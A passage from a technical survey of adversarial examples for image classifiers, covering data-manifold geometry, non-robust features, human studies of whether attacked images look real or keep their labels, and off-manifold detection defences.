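More data from the line would not fix this. In gradient descent, the update to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Since x₂ is zero in every example, its weight stays at its random initial value. The individual weights can also be much smaller than 10. With 10,000 unused inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the combined gradient off the line would still have a length of √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10.

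Stutz and colleagues make a more general argument. If a well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image, the loss has no slope along the manifold. Its gradient must then be perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient starts by leaving the manifold. This gives the direction of the attack but not how far it has to go.

### Letters drawn by a known program

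Stutz and colleagues tested the prediction on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated it by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. To measure how far an adversarial example x̃ lay from the manifold, they searched for the transformation that brought the original letter, in its original font, as close as possible to x̃. The distance to the manifold is ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂, where π(x̃) is the resulting image.

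The adversarial examples came from PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, each stopped once the label changed. For almost all of the 4,377 examples measured, π(x̃), the projection of the adversarial example onto the manifold, was the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A perturbation of length 1 at 45° to the manifold would have ended about 0.71 away from it.

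EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, contains handwritten digits rather than images generated by a program, so Stutz and colleagues had to approximate its manifold. They found the 50 images nearest to each adversarial example and treated the flat subspace through those images and the original as the local manifold. The distance from the adversarial example to this subspace again matched the size of the perturbation, while examples from a search over latent codes lay closer to the subspace. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave similar results on both datasets.

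However, a random perturbation would also leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. Its component within a 50-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space would be only about √(50/784), or a quarter, of its length. It would therefore end about 97% of its length away from the subspace. For the six transformation parameters of FONTS, this distance would be above 99%. The measurements therefore show that the perturbations leave the manifold, but not that the attack favours off-manifold directions more than chance would.

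Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one in both ways. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that their generative models reproduced less well. The success rate of the ordinary pixel attack hardly changed with test error, except for adversarially trained classifiers. For one type of network, it stayed near 100% whatever the test error.

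If on-manifold adversarial examples resemble the errors in a test set, training on them should reduce test error. On FONTS, it reduced error substantially, especially when training images were scarce, and a learned VAE-GAN worked as well or nearly as well as the true generator. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and the CelebA faces, where the learned manifold was least accurate.

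The generative model seems to cause most of this decline. When Stutz and colleagues replaced it with a search for the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation, the gain returned on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and exceeded the gain from random transformations. A single generator for all classes did worse than separate generators for each class. It slightly raised test error on FONTS and EMNIST because too many of its images crossed into another class but kept the old label.

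### Curves with exact labels

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, removed two of these difficulties by creating a dataset with unlimited images whose true labels a program can compute. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points on the curve, from which the program computes both the image and the label. The image is a differentiable function of the code, so an attacker can use gradients to search over codes. The attacker can then recompute the true label instead of assuming that it stayed the same.

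A standard image network trained on 66 million curves, each used once, correctly classified 98.75% of test curves and 98.72% of curves from a different generator. With about 33,000 training curves, accuracy on the same kind of curve was only 89.35%.

| Attack | Accuracy on the true label |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Latent search, at its most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Pixel perturbation with an L2 size of 0.15 | 12.86% |
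| The same pixel perturbation, after training with pixel noise | 92.84% |

A perturbation of size 0.15 changes a typical pixel by 0.0025, less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an image file. The pixel attack still caused errors on 87% of curves, compared with 5% for the latent attack. Because limits on changes to the code and to pixels are not comparable, Kindermans and Staats tried nine limits for the code and reported the most damaging one.

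The 94.8% is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible latent attack. Accuracy rose again when the search was allowed larger changes to the latent code, which could not happen with a perfect attack. The search raises the loss for the original label, so it can carry a curve past the true boundary to a place where the new label is correct and easy to recognise, and it probably missed some errors on the way.

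Kindermans and Staats also estimated how difficult each curve was by finding the smallest change to its code that altered the true label. To avoid repeating the mistakes of the network under attack, they took the search direction from a second network trained on other curves. The smallest change they tried altered the true label of only 6% of ordinary test curves, compared with 53% of the curves that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves, though not as close as the test errors. Many looked ambiguous even to people. The pixel attack, by contrast, caused errors on easy and difficult curves alike.

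They then trained a new network on curves with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical L2 size of 4.8, far larger than the perturbation, so images within 0.15 of a clean curve now lay well inside the training distribution. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves. This matches the prediction from the line example. With noise in x₂, a weight of 10 would raise the training loss, so gradient descent would reduce the weight.

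Noise training became harder at higher resolution. On 120 × 120 images, a perturbation with the same average change per pixel has twice the L2 size than it has at the lower resolution, and it cut a noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. The strongest latent attack left a network trained without noise at 98.62% accuracy. The added pixels therefore gave the pixel attack more directions to exploit, while errors on the manifold became rarer.

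### Errors close by on a known manifold

On some manifolds, nearly every point is close to a misclassified one, even though random testing never finds an error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on, so the true label depends only on distance from the centre.

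After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran a gradient attack that moved each point back onto the sphere after every step, so the point stayed on the manifold and kept its true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

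They proved that small distances like this are unavoidable in high dimensions if the classifier makes any appreciable share of errors. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

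The formula describes the best case, in which all the errors lie in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator and is close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues measured 60 networks of three designs and found that the distances to the nearest error were close to the formula's limit.

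Enough data and a suitable model can still remove the errors. A simpler network that squares its internal values learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. Trained on one million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range a perfect boundary requires.

Two features of the spheres limit what they can show about images. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so only one direction leaves it, whereas the manifold hypothesis assumes nearly all directions leave the manifold of images. The theorem also relies on the sphere's symmetry, but handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network had a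 lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. Adversarial examples on MNIST are therefore closer than the test error requires.

### Are on-manifold errors generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because the data distribution could produce them. The claim is correct by that definition, and the fact that test error and attack success fall together supports it. It does not follow that test error measures on-manifold robustness, because an attack depends on how close the misclassified regions are to typical inputs, and test error gives only the share of the manifold they cover.

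The two quantities can differ widely. On the curves, the latent search raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%. On the spheres, random testing found no errors in 20 million attempts, but the search found some near typical points. The manifold's dimension is one likely reason for such gaps, since the attack on the spheres found no errors when Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions.

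### Measuring departures on photographs

Leaving the data manifold is hard to define for photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort pictures differently and that compression adds artefacts. Camera noise also affects individual pixels, so real photographs spread out around any smooth surface. A tiny perturbation may be smaller than that spread, even if no camera would produce its exact pattern.

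Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, estimated the direction of the manifold with an autoencoder. They encoded an image, slightly changed each of the k numbers in its code, and decoded the results. The k resulting image changes span a flat approximation of the manifold around that image. They divided the length of a PGD perturbation by the length of its projection onto this flat space. A ratio of 1 means the perturbation lies entirely along the manifold, and higher ratios mean it is closer to perpendicular. For a random direction in n dimensions, the expected ratio is about √(n/k).

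| Dataset | n | k | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for PGD perturbations | Distance of on-manifold PGD relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The perturbations make angles of about 74° to 80° with the estimated manifold, so they mostly point away from it. Compared with a random direction, they are closer to perpendicular on CIFAR-10 but further from it on MNIST and ImageNet. In the line example, the ratio is 10, compared with 1.4 for a random direction in two dimensions. The perturbations for the real classifiers show no such strong bias away from the manifold, so the large number of off-manifold dimensions could explain most of why they point away from it.

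The last column mostly restates the angle, so it adds little separate evidence. If a classifier is nearly linear around an image, the shortest route along the manifold is longer than the unrestricted one by the ratio in the second-to-last column. Shamir and colleagues also report that the on-manifold part of a perturbation accounts for 8%, 4% and 2% of its effect on the classifier's scores. The same linear approximation gives 7%, 3% and 3%.

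The autoencoder's reconstruction error is another weakness. On average, its reconstructions differed from the originals by an L2 distance of 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the adversarial perturbations were about 0.3 and 0.15. The mean squared errors that Shamir and colleagues report imply smaller distances, but these still exceed the perturbations on both datasets. They therefore measured the direction of a surface that was further from the photograph than the adversarial example was. For these two datasets, they also trained the autoencoder on only two classes.

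### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir and colleagues use these measurements to support an account of how adversarial examples arise during training. In this account, a new network starts with a randomly placed decision boundary. Training first pulls the boundary close to the whole data manifold, then pushes it slightly to one side of each training image, creating shallow dimples. The boundary might pass just below a cat photograph and just above a guacamole photograph. The shortest way to change the cat photograph's label is then to cross the nearby dimple, rather than take the much longer route towards real guacamole photographs.

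This would explain why the perturbations are small and do not look like the target class. In experiments with two and three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues could plot the boundary and watch both phases. On CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. The fall in distance fits the account but does not show the shape of the boundary. They also leave open why a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

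### Features that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays at or above zero under the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including ones people cannot see.

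To test whether such features exist, they perturbed each training image until a standard classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They then trained new classifiers on it and tested them on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
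|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the harder test, because the visible content of every image in that row points to the wrong answer. In the random version, traces of visible features could leak through the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh, which found that this leakage gives a small amount of accuracy.

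This experiment would fail on the line example. The attack might turn (2, 0) into (1.96, −0.4) with the label "negative", and (−2, 0) into (−1.96, 0.4) with the label "positive". A new linear classifier trained from zero on such points would learn a negative weight on x₁ and mislabel every point on the original line. Its weight on x₂ would be correct but would not help, because x₂ never varies in real data. The results on photographs suggest that at least some perturbations change something that varies between real classes.

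Suppose we change the example slightly, so that x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Alone, x₁ predicts the class with 84% accuracy and x₂ with 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 40x₂. The typical point (1, 0.1) is only 0.125 from the boundary. Here the large weight on x₂ comes from the data, and removing it would reduce accuracy.

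The perturbed point has an x₂ of about −0.025, which is ordinary for the other class, so the perturbation doesn't need to leave the range of real data. Just past the boundary, the other class is more probable. Whether the classifier has made a mistake depends on where the true label comes from. People who can see only x₁ would keep the original label, but the new one is more probable under the data-generating process. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to a similar example that Tsipras and co-authors used to argue that robustness and accuracy conflict. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, a perturbed input whose most probable label has changed is not an adversarial example.

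Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the relabelling experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary lies one unit below each cat and one unit above each picture of guacamole. The attack moves the cats down two units and the guacamole up two. A second network, trained on the results with the labels swapped, must put its boundary above the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole, now labelled "cat". If it also leaves a gap of one unit on each side, its boundary is in the same place as the first network's, and it classifies the unmodified pictures correctly.

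This explanation works only if the second network separates the pictures by their small vertical shifts, even though it could fit the new labels just as well using their visible content. Shamir and colleagues present it with a diagram rather than a dedicated experiment. They regard the two accounts as complementary and suggest that non-robust features correspond to off-manifold directions.

Ilyas and colleagues also accept that non-robust features may not be the only cause, and cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one set of network weights. The two versions of the line example illustrate the difference, since the weight of 10 is left over from a random start and the weight of 40 reflects a real pattern. The curves of Kindermans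 and Staats also suggest that adversarial examples do not require accidental patterns in a dataset, since their generator was designed to avoid such patterns and the pixel attack still worked.

Other replies question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless artefacts. If so, an attack could exploit a pattern that people use but would not expect to determine the label on its own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in their own right, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

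### Perturbations of robust classifiers

The direction of the smallest perturbation also depends on how the classifier was trained. If training reduced the weight on x₂ in the original line example from 10 to 0.1, the smallest perturbation from (2, 0) would have length 1.99 and run almost along the line, at an angle of about 6°. Researchers have found that the gradients of robust image classifiers often show recognisable shapes, while those of ordinary ones look like noise.

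Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They prove that a model's gradients lie approximately on the manifold if the model is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. They also show that an ideal classifier, which gives the true probability of every label, has this off-manifold robustness. In experiments, they found it in models from three kinds of robust training: adversarial training with PGD, training with a penalty on the size of the gradient, and randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input. Models with more off-manifold robustness also had gradients more like those of a generative model.

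Shamir and colleagues expect the same change for a different reason. They argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which increases the distance to the decision boundary off the manifold but leaves the distance along the manifold about the same. The on-manifold part of the gradient then becomes relatively larger.

A recognisable perturbation can still leave the manifold. When Kindermans and Staats attacked their noise-trained network, the perturbations concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve instead of covering the image in a checkerboard pattern, as they had before. Kindermans and Staats knew the generator, so they could separate each perturbation into parts on and off the manifold. Most of its effect still came from the off-manifold part.

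## Do the examples look real and keep their true label?

People have to judge whether an adversarial image looks genuine and what it shows, because measurements of angle and distance cannot determine either. Papers that call their images "natural" or "imperceptible" often conflate three properties. An image is close if it resembles a particular original. It is plausible if somebody who has never seen the original would take it for a genuine, unmodified image. It preserves its label if people would still give it the intended class.

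An image can be close to the original, look plausible, and keep its true label, but it can also have any two of these properties without the third. A photograph of a cat with visible noise added is close to the original and still shows a cat, but it looks altered. A diffusion model might redraw the photograph as a different cat, which would be plausible and correctly labelled but not close to the original. Changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 8 into a convincing 3, which is close to the original and plausible but has a new true label.

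| Property | Search near an original, by a pixel norm | Search through a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Guaranteed in the chosen norm | Not guaranteed, unless the attack adds a limit |
| Plausibility | Guaranteed only if nobody can see the change | Encouraged by the generator, but dependent on its quality |
| Label preservation | Assumed from closeness | Encouraged by a class input or prompt, or assumed from a small change to the code |

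Only the closeness of a norm-bounded image holds by construction. Everything else in the table needs a check.

### Can people spot the altered images?

Fazlija and colleagues tested plausibility with SCOOTER, a standard procedure for collecting human ratings online. They gathered complete ratings from 346 people for six attacks that have no pixel-norm limit. Three change colours. SemAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation, cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and NCF recolours regions according to the colours found in real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP samples images that are likely to fool the classifier but keep the content of the original.

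All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. Fazlija and colleagues had removed photographs with borders, filters or other obvious edits, because participants might reasonably call those modified.

Participants first took a colour-blindness test and then had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw one image at a time, without its original beside it, so the ratings measure how real an image looks rather than how close it is to its original. Six further images served as attention checks.

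Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare ratings of real and adversarial images, because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test would not prove that the images look alike. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than a set margin, then checks whether the data rule that out in both directions. They chose a margin of 0.2 after simulating 50 million groups of 50 participants for each colour attack. The average rating of real photographs varied between groups by almost 0.2 in either direction.

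| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, adversarial images | Mean rating, real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

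All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing it does not by itself prove a difference, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. Newer and more complex methods did not always do better. SemAdv only tries random colour shifts until one works, yet its images received higher ratings than those of four of the other five attacks.

People were less sure that real photographs were real when these were mixed with images from AdvPP or ACA, and they took about 23 minutes to finish rather than 18 or 19. Because the ratings of real photographs depend on the images shown with them, the gap between the ratings of real and adversarial images is a better basis for comparing attacks than the adversarial rating alone. ACA moves ahead of SemAdv when they are compared by this gap.

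ACA also shows that an image can look plausible without staying close to the original. Its images were among the more convincing, but Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. AdvPP made subtler changes, mainly sharpening edges and deforming parts of the background.

NCF fooled the classifier most often and AdvPP least often, but people found AdvPP's images the most convincing and NCF's the least. Fazlija and colleagues later tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to transfer between classifiers, and found that it also combined good ratings with a low success rate. Its images had a mean rating of −0.52, against 0.49 for real photographs, and it fooled the classifier only 3.6% of the time. The raters saw only images that had fooled the classifier, so AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA may owe part of their good ratings to photographs that needed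 little alteration.

The robust target probably made the changes easier to see, because an attack has to make larger perturbations to fool a classifier that resists small ones. The NCF and cAdv images were more conspicuous than the samples in the papers that introduced those attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust classifier and the earlier papers' choice of flattering samples may both have contributed. Participants were also looking for modifications, so casual viewers might notice fewer. They rated no images from a norm-bounded attack, so the study doesn't show whether diffusion images look more or less genuine than images with pixel noise.

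### Can software replace the raters?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so researchers often rely on automated quality measures. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the six attacks on eight such measures and added up the rankings. The result was almost the reverse of the human ranking, with NCF first at 31 of a possible 40 points and AdvPP and ACA last at 17 and 11.

Part of the reversal may come from the number of images. One of the measures was a Fréchet distance similar to FID, and such distances tend to be higher for small sets of images. NCF produced about 2,700 successful images and had a distance of 147, while AdvPP produced only 241 and had a distance of 1,865. Across the attacks other than cAdv, the distance rises steadily as the number of images falls. SemAdv and AdvPP ranked first on the kernel distance, whose standard estimate does not have this bias. This weakens the overall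 ranking as evidence against automated measures.

Comparing individual images avoids this problem, but the results were still poor. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, including LPIPS. The best, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human ratings for SemAdv, but it rarely exceeded 0.3 for the other attacks and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. Some disagreement is expected because the measures assess closeness to the original, whereas the raters judged plausibility without seeing it. An ACA image can be far from its original and still look plausible. The LPIPS figures that papers report for diffusion attacks therefore measure distance from the original and are not evidence that people would accept the image as genuine.

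Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to rate each image on the same scale. It rated 96% of real photographs as real and flagged between 89% and 95% of the images from four attacks as modified. It flagged 61% of ACA's images and 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to judge. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as more real than modified. The ratings cost under $5 per attack, so GPT-4o could be used to screen out crude attacks.

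### How visible are norm-bounded perturbations?

A limit on pixel changes does not determine how visible they will be. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports two small studies of attacks on models that process both images and text. In one, participants labelled 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images as "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the perturbed images at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8. But they also wrongly flagged more of the clean images at the lower limit, so some of their correct answers there may have been guesses.

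In the other study, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a limit of 16, and selected the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to choose half of the images, these percentages compare the attacks with one another but don't measure how often people would notice each one. Even so, attacks with the same limit differed greatly in how perturbed their images looked.

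How a perturbation is spread over the image may explain some of these differences. An L1 limit restricts only the total change, so an attack can concentrate it in a few conspicuous pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that adding a cap of 4/255 on the change to each pixel reduced success against a ResNet-50 only from 89.4% to 85.5% and moved the images closer to the originals on learned perceptual measures. The paper acknowledges that these measures do not establish what human observers would notice.

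### Small changes that alter the true label

Evaluations of norm-bounded attacks normally assume that a perturbed image keeps the original image's label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption by searching for "invariance adversarial examples", which are slightly altered images whose true label changes while the classifier's answer stays the same.

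For a given digit from MNIST, their automated attack does the following:

1. Take training images of other classes and slightly rotate or shift them, which leaves their labels unchanged.
2. Choose the transformed image closest to the digit under the norm.
3. Change the digit towards that image as far as the limit allows. In the L0 version, which counts changed pixels, group the differences into clusters and apply only some of them, to keep the change small.

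One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

The L0 attack changed the true label of 55 out of 100 digits, altering an average of 26 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual edits on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. Many MNIST robustness tests have used the 0.3 limit, which is large enough to turn some digits into other digits.

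These changes make some robustness certificates less meaningful. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But its answers matched the labels that people gave the altered images only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where that label no longer applies. By contrast, the digits that Song and colleagues generated to fool certified classifiers lay outside the certified region.

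Robust training made this type of error more common. Among the successful examples with a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at the same limit never did. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and tidied, and may include nothing like the altered ones.

#### Why no single limit works

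Suppose an input lies at 0 on a line, and its true label changes at 1 on the right and at −3 on the left. A classifier that keeps its answer only within a distance of 1 may make a mistake at −2. One that keeps its answer within a distance of 2 avoids that mistake but mislabels every point between 1 and 2. No single radius prevents both errors, because the true label changes at different distances on the two sides.

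In principle, a better distance measure would solve this if it placed every image closer to all the others in its class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could use it to label any new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Perceptual measures such as LPIPS may be better approximations than pixel norms, but the same obstacle applies to them.

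Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a goldfinch is replaced by a pineapple with an L2 change of 19, though random noise of the same size is imperceptible. In any dataset with small objects, a small L2 change can alter the true label, because covering a small object changes few pixels. They also cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and other work in which a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

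### People's labels for a strong attack

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked whether a standard attack accidentally changes an image's true label, which Tramèr and colleagues had tried to do deliberately. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, a record at the time, and mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 adversarial test images.

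Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, labelled these 2,629 difficult images and gave their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unmodified versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the adversarial images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full adversarial test set would be 90.46%. This corresponds to about 64% on the difficult images alone, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

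Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the classifier, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. Most of the rest showed nothing that people could clearly recognise.

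Removing the invalid images raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. More than a fifth of the classifier's apparent errors under attack were therefore not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because their true label was no longer clear. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from classifiers of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90% regardless of the computing power used in training. Invalid images may explain this ceiling, since the estimate for people was also about 90% before those images were removed, but both estimates could be wrong.

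The study has clear weaknesses. It had only three human labellers, all from the team, and CIFAR-10 images measure just 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The attack was designed to fool the classifier, not people, so the 90.46% does not measure human robustness.

The result applies mainly to robust classifiers. Perturbations far too small to turn one object into another fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A robust network resists those, and the larger changes that do fool it tend to follow recognisable shapes, as the previous section described. The assumption that a norm limit preserves the true label is thus least reliable for the classifiers that do best on norm-bounded tests. AutoAttack also looks for any error within its limit, not the nearest one, so a minimum-norm attack might have fooled the classifier on some of the same photographs with a smaller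 change that left the object intact.

### Labels after a search through a generative model

A search through a generative model doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, and raising the classifier's loss can change an image's true class as easily as the classifier's prediction. Kindermans and Staats saw this with their curves, and Zhao and colleagues' altered churches may have become towers. A class-conditional generator reduces the risk but does not remove it. In Song and colleagues' human checks, 9% to 16% of the images made against adversarially trained classifiers did not show their intended class.

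High plausibility ratings cannot replace such a check, because a realistic picture of a tower is not a valid adversarial example of a church. SCOOTER's participants judged whether images looked modified, not what they showed, so the labels of its diffusion images remain untested. There is some reason to doubt the labels of ACA's images, because Fazlija and colleagues say ACA usually draws the main object abstractly.

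In Bartoldson and colleagues' norm-bounded test, 28% of images lost their label, a higher share than among Song and colleagues' generated images. The two studies used different datasets, classifiers and rules for accepting a label, so the comparison cannot rank the methods. But it weakens the case for the usual practice of asking people to label generated images while assuming that norm-bounded images keep their labels, at least when the classifier under attack is robust.

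## Can the examples be detected or cleaned?

The smallest perturbations usually move an input off the data manifold, so a defender can look for inputs that lie off it. A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using ordinary images, for example so that the detector rejects 5% of them. A purifier is instead designed to move the input back to the manifold before it reaches the classifier.

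Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call the assumption behind such defences the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold. For such a defence to work, the perturbation must point away from the manifold and be large compared with the distance between ordinary images and the defender's approximation of the manifold.

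### Measuring distance from the data

Kernel density estimation compares an input's hidden features with those of training images. Let h(x) be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and let X_t be the training images with the label t that the classifier gives x. The score is

KDE(x) = the average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ²) over all images s in X_t

A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to this average, and one at distance 3σ contributes about 0.0001. The detector rejects inputs with low scores, because they lie far from the training images of their predicted class.

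Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest training points, the estimate is −1 divided by the average of ln(rᵢ/r_k). Suppose the training data lie on a line, and the five points nearest to an input on that line are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 away. The estimate is 1.5. If the input moves one unit straight off the line, all five distances are between 1.00 and 1.12, and the estimate rises to 16.

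The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average for a class, relative to how much that class varies in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 5 where it is 0.1. Shifts off the manifold, where the class varies little, therefore count more than equally large shifts along it.

MagNet passes the input through an autoencoder trained on ordinary images and rejects the input if the reconstruction error, the difference between input and output, is too large. This works poorly when the autoencoder also reproduces ordinary images badly. If the reconstruction stays the same, a perturbation can change the error by no more than its own size. In Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, the perturbations were tiny compared with the error.

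PixelDefend uses the likelihood of an image under a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The product of the predicted probabilities is the probability of the whole image. Li and colleagues use a different generative model and reject an image x if −log p(x) exceeds its average on the training data by a chosen number of standard deviations. They cite evidence that generative models fail to detect some kinds of outlier, so a high likelihood does not guarantee that an input resembles the data.

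### Why a detector is one more constraint

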